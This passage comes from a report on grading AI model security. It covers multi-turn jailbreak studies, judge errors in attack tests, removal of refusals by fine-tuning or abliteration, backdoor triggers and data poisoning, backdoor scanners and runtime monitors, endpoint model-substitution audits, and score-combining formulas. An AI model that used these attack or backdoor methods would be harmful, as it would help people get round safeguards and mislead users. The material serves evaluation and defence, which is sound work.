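| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

Gemma came fifth on single messages but first in conversations. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on safety may explain this. Gemma is also by far the smallest of the eight models, so it may be less able to follow a long exchange or do what the attacker wants.

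The rise from 13 to 64 percent doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the single messages came from the private collection, while the conversations were based on the 96 goals. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the conversations in which it had played the attacker. The number of conversations is unclear too. Chang and colleagues report 499 across all models, or about 62 per model, but pairing every goal with every strategy would take 480 per model. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

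A later Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), found that conversation doesn't always raise the attack success rate. It tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18 percent on single prompts to 73 percent in conversations. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34 percent to 8 percent, the lowest conversation rate of any model tested. A scorer therefore can't estimate one rate by multiplying the other by a fixed factor.

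Conley and Chang's margins of error are probably too small. They counted an average of 4.8 attacks in each conversation and treated every attack as a separate trial, but attacks within a conversation are related, since a model that has started to fail may keep failing. GPT-5.4, for example, failed about 25 percent of the time. Its margin would be roughly 4 percentage points if each of the approximately 466 attacks per model counted separately, and about 9 points if each of the roughly 97 conversations counted only once. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

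Defences that stop single-message attacks can also fail over a longer conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines a Llama 3 model hardened with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, single-message attacks on the hardened model succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on average. Automated conversations that escalated gradually succeeded 54.2 percent of the time.

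### Errors by the judge

The judge can change a result even when the model's replies stay the same. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected 1,040 replies to GCG attacks from two Llama models and ran eight automated judges on them. The first author also labelled every reply by hand. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
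|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the human counted as successes, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, a filter for harmful text, flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human did not count as successes. Nearly all of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The filter checks only the reply, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous.

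A judge can also produce a plausible total when most of the successes it counts are wrong, so comparing totals alone can make it look accurate. Across both models, the OpenAI Moderation filter counted 58 successes (5.6 percent) and the human counted 48 (4.6 percent), but only 13 of the filter's 58 matched the human's.

Some judges rate the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and the tester decides which ratings count as a successful attack. With one such judge, counting ratings of 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. The human labels come from one person, and another might reasonably decide that an absurd fake news story harms nobody, so they are not an absolute standard either. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attack tests and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition.

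Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge error. If α is the true success rate, then on average:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. But the judge makes different kinds of error on the two:

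| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes caught | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each model, but researchers rarely do this.

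As with file scanners, false alarms matter most when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 1 percent of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90 percent of the successes but also flags 4 percent of the failures. The measured success rate will be about 4.9 percent, and more than four in five of the counted successes will be mistakes. Most of the 10 successes in the earlier example could be such mistakes, and the interval of 2.7 to 9.0 percent does not account for them. The tester should read all 10 replies, since there are so few.

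### The operator's settings and the attacker's effort

A company that runs a model can change how it responds to attacks by adding filters for harmful requests and replies, and by writing a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user's message. Conley and Chang tested the models without these additions, so their results may be too pessimistic for a well-protected product. Other settings also affect the results. When they turned on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88 to 43 percent.

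An attacker who runs an open-weight model controls all these settings, and can write a system prompt that encourages harmful answers and run the model with no filter.

Even without access to the weights, a modest effort can get a model to comply with requests it refuses when asked directly. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked without changes and took about 15 minutes to use.

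Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave the same model 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, after testing it with two established automated attacks, including GCG. Both results can be right, because a model may resist old attacks and fail against a newer one. But a user who saw only the 93.5 would badly overestimate how hard the model is to misuse.

FAR.AI has since tried measuring the attacker's effort directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest cost was more than 100 times the lowest. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 that worked across requests. A cost is easier to interpret than a percentage, since a company can compare it with what an attacker stands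 to gain. But the estimate depends on the testers' skill, and it can fall suddenly if somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI's evaluations account for effort by letting the attacker choose among methods. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100 percent of harmful requests when CAISI tested them with public jailbreaks in 2025, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the US models.

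CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2. The scenarios combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the attack (emails, calendar events and documents). For each combination, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success rate on another. This imitates an attacker who practises first, and it avoids inflating the success rate by choosing and scoring an attack on the same examples.

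CAISI also used an automated system that kept looking for better attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. This test is more demanding than a fixed list of attacks, but it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with cyberattacks by giving it 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. With so few requests, the exact refusal rate is uncertain. If a model complied with 3 of 30, the 95 percent interval for its compliance rate would run from about 3 to 26 percent.

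CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each reply contained. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an answer obtained with a jailbreak is not always useful. A judge that checks only for refusals would count an answer as a success whether or not it was useful.

CAISI tested the closed US models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, including filters that run outside the model. This makes the comparison fair for the products people can use, but it doesn't show whether the models themselves would behave differently without the filters.

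The danger also depends on capability, because a model may be willing to help with an attack but unable to. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while two leading closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2 to 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, so these rates don't carry over directly to real companies.

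### Removing refusals from the weights

Anyone who holds the weights can change the model itself, not just the prompts. One way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on examples of complying with harmful requests. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, reports that this worked on an open-weight DeepSeek model and on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune. Another method, abliteration, alters the internal features that produce refusals.

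Wan and colleagues tested two Llama models with GCG attacks and, separately, after removing the internal feature associated with refusing. The attack success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher with the feature removed than under GCG, depending on the model and the judge. By the human labels, GCG succeeded about 5 percent of the time, which is a poor guide to what someone who can edit the weights could achieve.

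CAISI calls its results for GLM-5.2 a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts. Removing refusals can damage a model. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes abliteration of the largest models as uncertain and says it often makes them perform worse. A damaged model may be less useful to a criminal, so a test of this risk should measure both how often the altered model complies and what it can still do.

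Some developers try to make such changes harder. Chang and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had described steps to reduce malicious fine-tuning, while the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not address safety or security. To check whether the described steps work, a tester would have to retrain the model in several ways, with a stated amount of data and computing power, and then repeat the attack test. The result would hold only for attackers with similar resources. A test of resistance to jailbreak prompts can't replace this one, because an attacker who retrains the model doesn't need a jailbreak.

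The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for all users at once. Struppek and colleagues point out that developers can't do this for open weights that people have already downloaded. A later version may refuse more requests, but anyone can keep using the old one.

Refusal tests are still useful to a company that runs an unmodified model for its customers, who can send messages but cannot retrain it. They are much less informative about misuse by people with their own copies, so a trust score should include a statement of which of these two risks its refusal tests address.

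### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A model learns to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but some of its training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and teach it to agree with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the same question begins with the phrase.

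A working backdoor of this kind succeeds almost every time the trigger is present. Otherwise, the model answers correctly about 88 percent of the time, as it would with no backdoor, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase sees nothing unusual.

Adding more ordinary prompts is unlikely to help. If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts, a test with 1,024 prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Even then, the tester would see only one odd reply and might put it down to chance. The judge might also overlook the reply, since most attack tests are not designed to catch harms like a wrong capital city.

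Planting a backdoor may take only a few hundred examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This held even though the larger models learned from far more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 6 billion.

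Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, so a model trained on 43 times as much data would take 43 times as many poisoned documents. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same, large models are no harder to poison than small ones. However, the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and many open-weight models are now much larger.

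Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker could leave poisoned documents. An honest publisher might therefore release a backdoored model without knowing it.

### How backdoor detectors work

A tester can look for a backdoor by searching for a phrase that makes the model misbehave. This is difficult because there are so many possible phrases and the tester doesn't know what the misbehaviour will be. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that methods that refine a guess step by step tend to be unstable on language models.

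The same paper describes BAIT, a detector that looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. BAIT gives the model an ordinary prompt and the first token of a possible reply, then lets the model continue. It repeats this with different prompts and with every token in the model's vocabulary. Normally the continuations vary with the prompt. If one starting token leads to the same text every time, that text may be what the attacker trained the model to produce. BAIT works only if the backdoor has a fixed output.

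Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for the trigger by exploiting the model's memory. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in three stages:

1. It prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data.
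2. It picks out short pieces of text that might be triggers.
3. It tests how the model reacts to each piece and ranks the candidates.

In the third stage, the scanner looks for several signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word) away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger may lead the model to produce one fixed sentence. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

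Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors that its researchers had planted. It reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it suits open-weight models, and it requires no retraining. But it is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors of this type.

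A trigger can also be a topic or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether it would reveal the trigger as Microsoft's approach assumes. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have set the backdoor off. The test covered just a simplified version of the scanner's first stage, but the later stages can only rank triggers that the first stage finds.

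Another approach is to monitor the model for misbehaviour while it is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect that it was about to follow its hidden behaviour. Given one such case and one normal case, the classifiers correctly identified which was which more than 99 percent of the time, without needing to know the trigger. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Such a monitor can raise an alarm only after somebody has used the trigger, so it is more useful to a company running a model than to a publisher grading one.

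Detectors don't repair models, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the main option after an alarm is to discard the model. A false alarm could therefore lead a company to discard a model that has no backdoor. Ordinary safety training often fails to remove backdoors, although specialised training has removed some in experiments without knowledge of the trigger.

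### What a dashboard can claim about backdoors

A backdoor check listed on a dashboard may be any of these methods, or something weaker. RiskRubric's adversarial prompts would reveal a backdoor only if one of them contained the trigger. HighFlame's comparison of the weights with a baseline might reveal that somebody has altered a model, but if the poisoned documents were in the original training data, the baseline has the backdoor too.

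The value of a clean result depends on which kinds of backdoor the detector can find. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of backdoors triggered by fixed phrases and none of those triggered by topics, and the two kinds are equally common. It will find 40 percent of all backdoors. If a model had a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor before the scan, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 0.6 percent.

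A dashboard should name the detector and its version, the model revision it scanned, and the kinds of backdoor its makers tested it on, with detection and false alarm rates for each kind. A scanner like Microsoft's can support the claim "no fixed trigger phrase found" for a particular revision, but not the broader claim "no backdoors". Microsoft itself recommends using its scanner as only one part of a wider defence.

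## Matching the score to the copy in use

A file scan or an attack test applies to one set of files run in one way, but dashboards usually list scores under a model's name. One name can cover several revisions, quantised copies (which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory), fine-tuned derivatives, and endpoints run by different companies. Some of the evidence behind a score carries over from one to another, but much of it doesn't.

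### One model over three days

Suppose a tester gives revision A of a model a grade of B on Monday. The file scan found nothing, the publisher's signature was valid, and 10 of 200 adversarial prompts succeeded.

On Tuesday, the publisher uploads a new chat template to fix a problem with tool use. The weights file has the same hash as before, so Monday's scan of it is still valid. But the tester has to scan the new template and, because it changes the text the model reads, repeat the attack test.

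Suppose a stranger converts the model to 4 bits and uploads it under another account. The publisher's signature doesn't cover this file, and nobody has scanned it or tested it with attacks. Only the background information still applies, such as what the original publisher disclosed about the training data.

A developer who downloads the original model by name on Thursday gets Tuesday's revision. If the dashboard shows only the name and a grade of B, the developer cannot tell that the grade belongs to Monday's files. With the hash of revision A, the developer could request exactly those files.

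| Copy | What carries over from the original's score | What needs a new check |
|---|---|---|
| New revision | Scans of unchanged files | Changed files, and behaviour if they affect what the model reads or does |
| Quantised copy | Background on training data and licence | File scan, identity of the converter, behaviour, backdoors |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Background on the base model | All of the above, plus the new training data |
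| Endpoint | Behaviour, if the revision, precision and settings match | Behaviour if they don't match or the host won't say, and how the host handles data |

A bad result for the original model is much stronger evidence about a copy than a clean result is. If the original has a backdoor, a quantised copy may well have it too, so the finding is a reason to avoid both.

### A revision that left the weights alone

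Tuesday's new template resembles a real case. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. A developer sent the model 4,000 test requests, and it produced only 218 valid tool calls. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 on the same benchmark.

Much of the trouble came from the chat template. For example, vLLM left out the text that marks the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's message instead of answering it. Moonshot corrected the template and a configuration file on Hugging Face, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. The fixes changed neither the model's name nor its weights.

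An agent can't misuse tools it can't call, so a hijacking test on the first revision might have given a reassuring result that no longer applied once the tools worked.

Even after the fixes, the model sometimes called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools listed in the request, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time. A company that chose the model because of a test on Moonshot's service, then ran the weights itself with vLLM, would not have had that protection.

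### Quantised copies that fail

Most people who run a language model on their own computer use a quantised copy, often made by someone other than the model's developer. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 downloads from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The downloads covered 15 model lines, and 291 were quantised. Patodiya first tested each download on 15 short programming tasks, then ran a full set of 164 on those that did much worse than higher-precision versions of the same model.

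Seven of the 305 models (2.3 percent) were useless. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. All seven were small models compressed to roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. They produced text at normal speed, without crashing or showing an error.

Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and the rebuilt weights matched the published ones exactly. The fault therefore lay in the conversion method rather than in tampering or file damage, and a perfect record of the files' origin would not have revealed it. For one 3-billion-parameter model, adding a calibration step, which uses sample text to decide where rounding errors matter most, raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing compression levels. A label such as "3-bit" is thus too vague to identify which copy was tested.

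These tests measured programming, so they don't show how often quantisation weakens a model's refusals. But a broken copy might score very well on an attack test, so testers should first check that it can still do ordinary work.

Quantisation can also be part of an attack. Patodiya cites research in which quantising a specially prepared model, including to the GGUF format, triggers malicious behaviour. The quantised copy could then be malicious even if tests of the full-precision original found nothing wrong and the person who made the copy was honest.

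### Fine-tuned derivatives

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and even light training for a harmless purpose can change its output on unrelated subjects. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, the model's replies already differed enough from the original's for a statistical test to tell them apart more than half the time.

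A detectable difference isn't necessarily dangerous. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on data unrelated to security, such as customer support conversations, can't assume that the model's resistance to hijacking is unaffected.

### Comparing an endpoint with the original weights

An endpoint's customers can't compute the hash of the weights, so they have to judge from its replies. Gao and colleagues developed their test mainly for this purpose. The auditor runs the original weights to get reference replies, sends the same prompts to the endpoint, and measures how similar the two groups of replies are. Similarity here means the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. The distance between the two groups is:

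distance = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the endpoint's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

Suppose two replies from the same group match at 12 positions on average, but a reply from one group matches a reply from the other at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both groups came from the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero. Auditors can measure how much distance chance alone produces by comparing the reference model with itself many times.

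In summer 2024 the researchers applied this test to 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models. They used 20 to 25 prompts per task, with an average of ten replies to each, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. One of Perplexity's differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, would have. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output.

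One of the two, Together, disclosed quantisation, yet all its endpoints passed, so a pass does not prove that an endpoint runs the original model unchanged. Liang co-founded Together, which is a conflict of interest, though the researchers state that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Why an unusual endpoint may still be honest

The 2024 audit shows that endpoints differ, but not why. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substituted models, reports that hosts choose the temperature, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting their choices. An auditor who compares an endpoint with only one reference setup may mistake one of these choices for a different model.

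This distinction is essential for someone accusing a host of fraud. It matters less for a security score, because an honest change to the system prompt can affect the attack success rate as much as a dishonest change of model. In both cases, the tester has to attack the endpoint itself.

Dishonest hosts can make it difficult to check which model is in use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a host could recognise unusual audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Its method needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint, which it ranks against several from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

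A host can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose attacks succeed 5 percent of the time on the advertised model and 50 percent on the substitute, and the host uses the substitute for one request in ten. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 percent. An attacker who keeps trying will soon reach the weaker model, so the overall rate may understate the risk.

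Whether an audit can detect a quantised copy depends on the prompts. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), researchers replaced a small 16-bit Qwen model with its 4-bit version. The audit flagged 42 percent of the 4-bit replies to prompts that allowed a wide variety of answers, but only 6 percent when the prompts left little room for variety, barely above the false alarm rate of about 5 percent.

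Some unofficial resellers of closed models seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to check eight model configurations from three such resellers, and the results broadly agreed with earlier signs that some of them were doing this. One reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official version on both mathematics and science questions. Open-weight models are easier to audit because anyone with enough computing power can run the genuine weights for comparison.

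### Moonshot's checks on companies that serve Kimi

Moonshot AI tests the companies that serve its models and publishes the results. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent each host 4,000 requests and compared the replies with those from its own service. The table gives some of the results for Kimi K2-0905 on 15 November 2025. "Agreement" measures how closely a host's model matched Moonshot's in deciding when to call a tool, and "valid calls" is the share of tool calls in the required format.

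| Host | Agreement | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 100% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |
| Baseten | 80% or more | 72% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72% |

Moonshot accepts 80 percent agreement because its own service averages 84 percent when it repeats the test. Groq and Nebius fell well short of 80 percent. Together had the lowest share of valid calls of any host, although it had passed every test in the 2024 audit. DeepInfra had a perfect result with one Kimi model but 87 percent with another that Moonshot tested on the same day. A host's good result with one model is therefore a poor guide to how well it runs another.

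Moonshot competes with these companies for customers, so it benefits when they look unreliable. But it has published half of its test set, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* offers an adapted version of the test, so customers can check a host themselves.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the complaints about the company's models to wrong sampling settings. It also describes a broader set of six tests for hosts, none of which measures resistance to attack. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which makes it expensive to retest every host after every update.

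### What the user of an endpoint has to check instead

The host of an endpoint takes on the risk of loading the model files, but its customers have to worry about what the host records, where it keeps the data, which filters it adds, and whether it changes the model without notice.

Fireworks scored perfectly on Moonshot's test of valid calls, but the test could not show how Fireworks stored customers' data. In October 2026, attackers reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider. The stolen data included chats from users of Notion, a workplace app that had used Fireworks to serve open-weight models and classify conversations. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the breach affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to anyone.

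*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data. Notion discovered during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some anyway. According to the timeline in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first reported a theft of only synthetic test data, then said four days later that customer data might have been stolen. No test of the model could have predicted the data retention, the theft or the change in Fireworks' account.

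Data rules also differ between hosts of the same model. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, says it never passes customers' data to a model's creator. Someone who uses a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service accepts DeepSeek's rules on retaining data and using it for training.

Silent updates are easier to monitor because the customer doesn't need the original weights. A customer can save an endpoint's replies to a fixed set of prompts and use Gao and colleagues' test to compare them with later replies.

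### What a dashboard has to publish

For a score to stay meaningful, users need to be able to match it to their own copy. That takes five pieces of information:

- Hash: the exact revision, or for a quantised copy the hash of the file itself.
- Test date: when the tester ran the scan or the attacks.
- Settings: precision, serving software, temperature, reasoning mode, system prompt and filters.
- Provider: who ran the model during the test.
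- Retesting rule: which events or how much time will trigger a new test.

Naming the provider is useful only if the tester also controls where the requests go. *KBF* (2026) tests an auditing method on 16 commercial endpoints. The researchers fixed the provider for each model and turned off automatic routing, which could have sent requests to another provider.

The retesting rule should depend on the kind of evidence. A hash match never expires, but a clean scan can become outdated when someone discovers a new way to hide code. Attack results become outdated faster, since a newly published jailbreak can defeat a model whose files haven't changed. Endpoints need retesting on a schedule because customers may not notice an update.

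Published scores only partly meet these requirements. Socket, a software security company, ties its scan results for Hugging Face models to an exact revision hash. Moonshot gives the date, temperature and provider, and promises periodic retests, but identifies the model only by name.

Endor Labs' explanation of its scores gives no revision, scan date or rescoring rule. According to the explanation, the company identifies file formats from file names and doesn't inspect the contents. If an attacker replaced a pickle file with a malicious one of the same name, the format factors would stay the same even after a rescore. HighFlame's explanation of its scoring has no retesting rule either.

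RiskRubric has described its scoring schedule in three ways. Sima announced monthly updates, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) states that each model is "scored daily". Gal Moyal of Noma Security told ReversingLabs that RiskRubric rescans a model whenever a new version is released and re-evaluates all models monthly. A user relying on a grade the week after a model update would need to know which schedule is correct.

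The second version of RiskRubric should make scores easier to trace. Catteddu's requirements for the organisations that run its scanners include keeping the raw test results for audit and declaring which version of the method they used. The scheme covers both models reached through an API and downloaded weights, so each grade will also need a label showing which of the two the scanner tested.

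## Turning many findings into one number

After testing one exact copy of a model, a scorer has very different kinds of results, such as a few scanner findings, a missing signature, an attack success rate and a half-finished model card. To publish a single number, the scorer has to decide how much each result counts and whether a good result can offset a bad one.

### Three rules for combining results

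A weighted average suits results on a common scale, such as 0 to 100. The scorer multiplies each result *s* by a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds the products:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A sum of penalties works from a list of findings. The scorer sets a number of points *p* for each severity and multiplies it by the number *n* of findings at that severity:

score = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … + pₖnₖ

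Zero is the best possible total, and there is no upper limit.

Under the worst-finding rule, the lowest result decides the score:

score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

For a list of findings, the equivalent is to report only the highest severity, as Hugging Face does with its scanners' verdicts.

A score of 80 means different things depending on how the results are combined. If the score is the model's worst result, every other result is at least 80, but if it is the average, one of the results could be very low.

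### HighFlame's points and risk levels

HighFlame publishes its whole formula, which is a sum of penalties:

score = 100 × critical + 50 × high + 10 × medium + 2 × low + 1 × info

It also gives each model a risk level, which depends on the number of findings at each severity, not on the total. The first condition that a model meets decides its level:

- Critical: at least one critical finding.
- High: at least three high findings.
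- Medium: at least one high finding or five medium ones.
- Low: at least one medium finding or five low ones.
- Safe: anything else.

The two outputs can disagree widely, as these combinations show:

| Findings | Points | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 critical | 100 | Critical |
| 2 high | 100 | Medium |
| 10 medium | 100 | Medium |
| 50 low | 100 | Low |
| 100 info | 100 | Safe |
| 2 high and 5 medium | 150 | Medium |
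| 4 low | 8 | Safe |

A model with one critical finding has fewer points than a model with two high and five medium findings, so it looks safer by points even though its level is worse. The level is the better guide if the critical finding is a file that runs a system command when loaded, because that file is no safer to open when the model has few other problems.

A model is still "Safe" with four low findings or any number of info findings. Only a total of zero points means a clean scan. HighFlame's short description of Low is "only low-severity issues", but under the published conditions a model with up to four medium findings is also Low.

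Taking the level from the total would keep the two outputs consistent, but enough minor problems could then outweigh a serious one. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* describes a scheme of this kind for AI agents. A critical risk adds 100 points, a high one 50, a medium one 25 and a low one 10. A total of 75 to 149 is High, and 150 or more is Critical. An agent with 15 low risks is therefore labeled Critical, while one with a single critical risk is labeled only High.

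### Why a more thorough scan can give a worse score

A sum of penalties tends to rise with the amount of checking. If a basic scanner reports two medium findings in a file and a more thorough one reports the same two plus 40 info findings, the file gets 20 points from the first scanner and 60 from the second on HighFlame's scale. Splitting a model into several files can have a similar effect. If a scanner reports the same medium problem once for each of 30 files, the model gets 300 points instead of 10. Totals are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the same scanner and repeated problems are counted the same way.

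Severity points also don't account for how likely a finding is to be correct. In the sample of 10,000 Hugging Face uploads that Ali and Case checked, only 1.4 percent of the flagged models were malicious. If a critical alarm had the same chance of being correct, its expected value would be 1.4 points instead of 100. A scorer could weight points this way, but only with a good estimate of the scanner's precision on ordinary uploads.

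Dividing the total by the number of findings would remove the penalty for thoroughness, but fixing minor findings could then make a model's score worse. A model with one critical and nine low findings has 118 points, or 11.8 per finding. If the publisher fixes five of the low findings, the average rises to 21.6. Qualys, a security company that scores the risk of computers and other assets, acknowledges the same fault in an older formula of its own. In *Platform Level TruRisk™ v2 Formula for Tags and Business Entities*, it warns that fixing a minor issue can sometimes raise the risk score, and that a group with 10 critical assets and 100 low-risk ones may still show a medium or low score.

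Combining the worst finding with the number of findings avoids both faults. In Qualys' *TruRisk™ Score for Tags and Business Entities*, the score starts from the riskiest asset's score, multiplied by 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, and rises with the number of assets in each risk band. A score for models could work the same way, starting from the worst finding and adding a little for each of the others. One critical finding would keep the score high, and more critical findings would raise it further.

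Scorers can also require that favorable evidence never lowers a score. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this property for a trust score covering skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The property makes sense for evidence that is hard to fake, but less so for likes. The fake OpenAI release had hundreds of likes from suspicious accounts, which would have raised its score if likes could only help.

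Bhardwaj's score also multiplies trust along a chain of dependencies. If a base model, a fine-tuned version and a quantised copy each had a trust value of 0.9, the quantised copy's overall trust would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. Multiplying is reasonable if each value is the probability that a link is sound and the links fail independently. A grade of 90 out of 100 isn't such a probability, so the product of several grades would look precise but have no clear meaning.

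### How an average hides a weak pillar

RiskRubric gives each of its six pillars a score from 0 to 100 and then combines them. Catteddu lists the weights for both versions:

| Pillar | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | None |
| Excessive Agency | None | 16% |

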